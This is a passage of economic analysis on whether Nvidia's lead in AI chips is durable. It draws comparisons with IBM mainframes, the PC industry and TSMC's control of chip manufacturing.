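AI buyers expand and replace their hardware much faster than mainframe customers did, so a leader's installed machines protect it less. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, only a quarter of the capacity in use two years from now will come from chips installed today. A rival that started from nothing and won half of all new sales would have about 37% of capacity by then.

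Software lasts longer than chips, however. Mainframe customers replaced their machines many times after 1964 but stayed with IBM because their programs ran only on its systems. Nvidia gets the same benefit whenever a customer replaces one generation of its GPUs with the next. Fast replacement gives rivals more chances to win orders, but only if the customer's software can run on their chips.

Challengers also need factories. Compaq and other PC makers could expand quickly because Intel wanted to sell processors to all of them. AMD overtook Intel in technology by using a better manufacturer. Nvidia already uses TSMC, as do most of its rivals, so a competitor can't expect a lasting advantage from a better factory. It also can't just order more chips during a shortage. Microsoft and Intel earned most of the PC industry's profits because they controlled the parts everyone needed. TSMC has a similar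 position in AI chips, so if competition eventually reduces Nvidia's margins, TSMC may be able to keep some of the difference by raising its prices.
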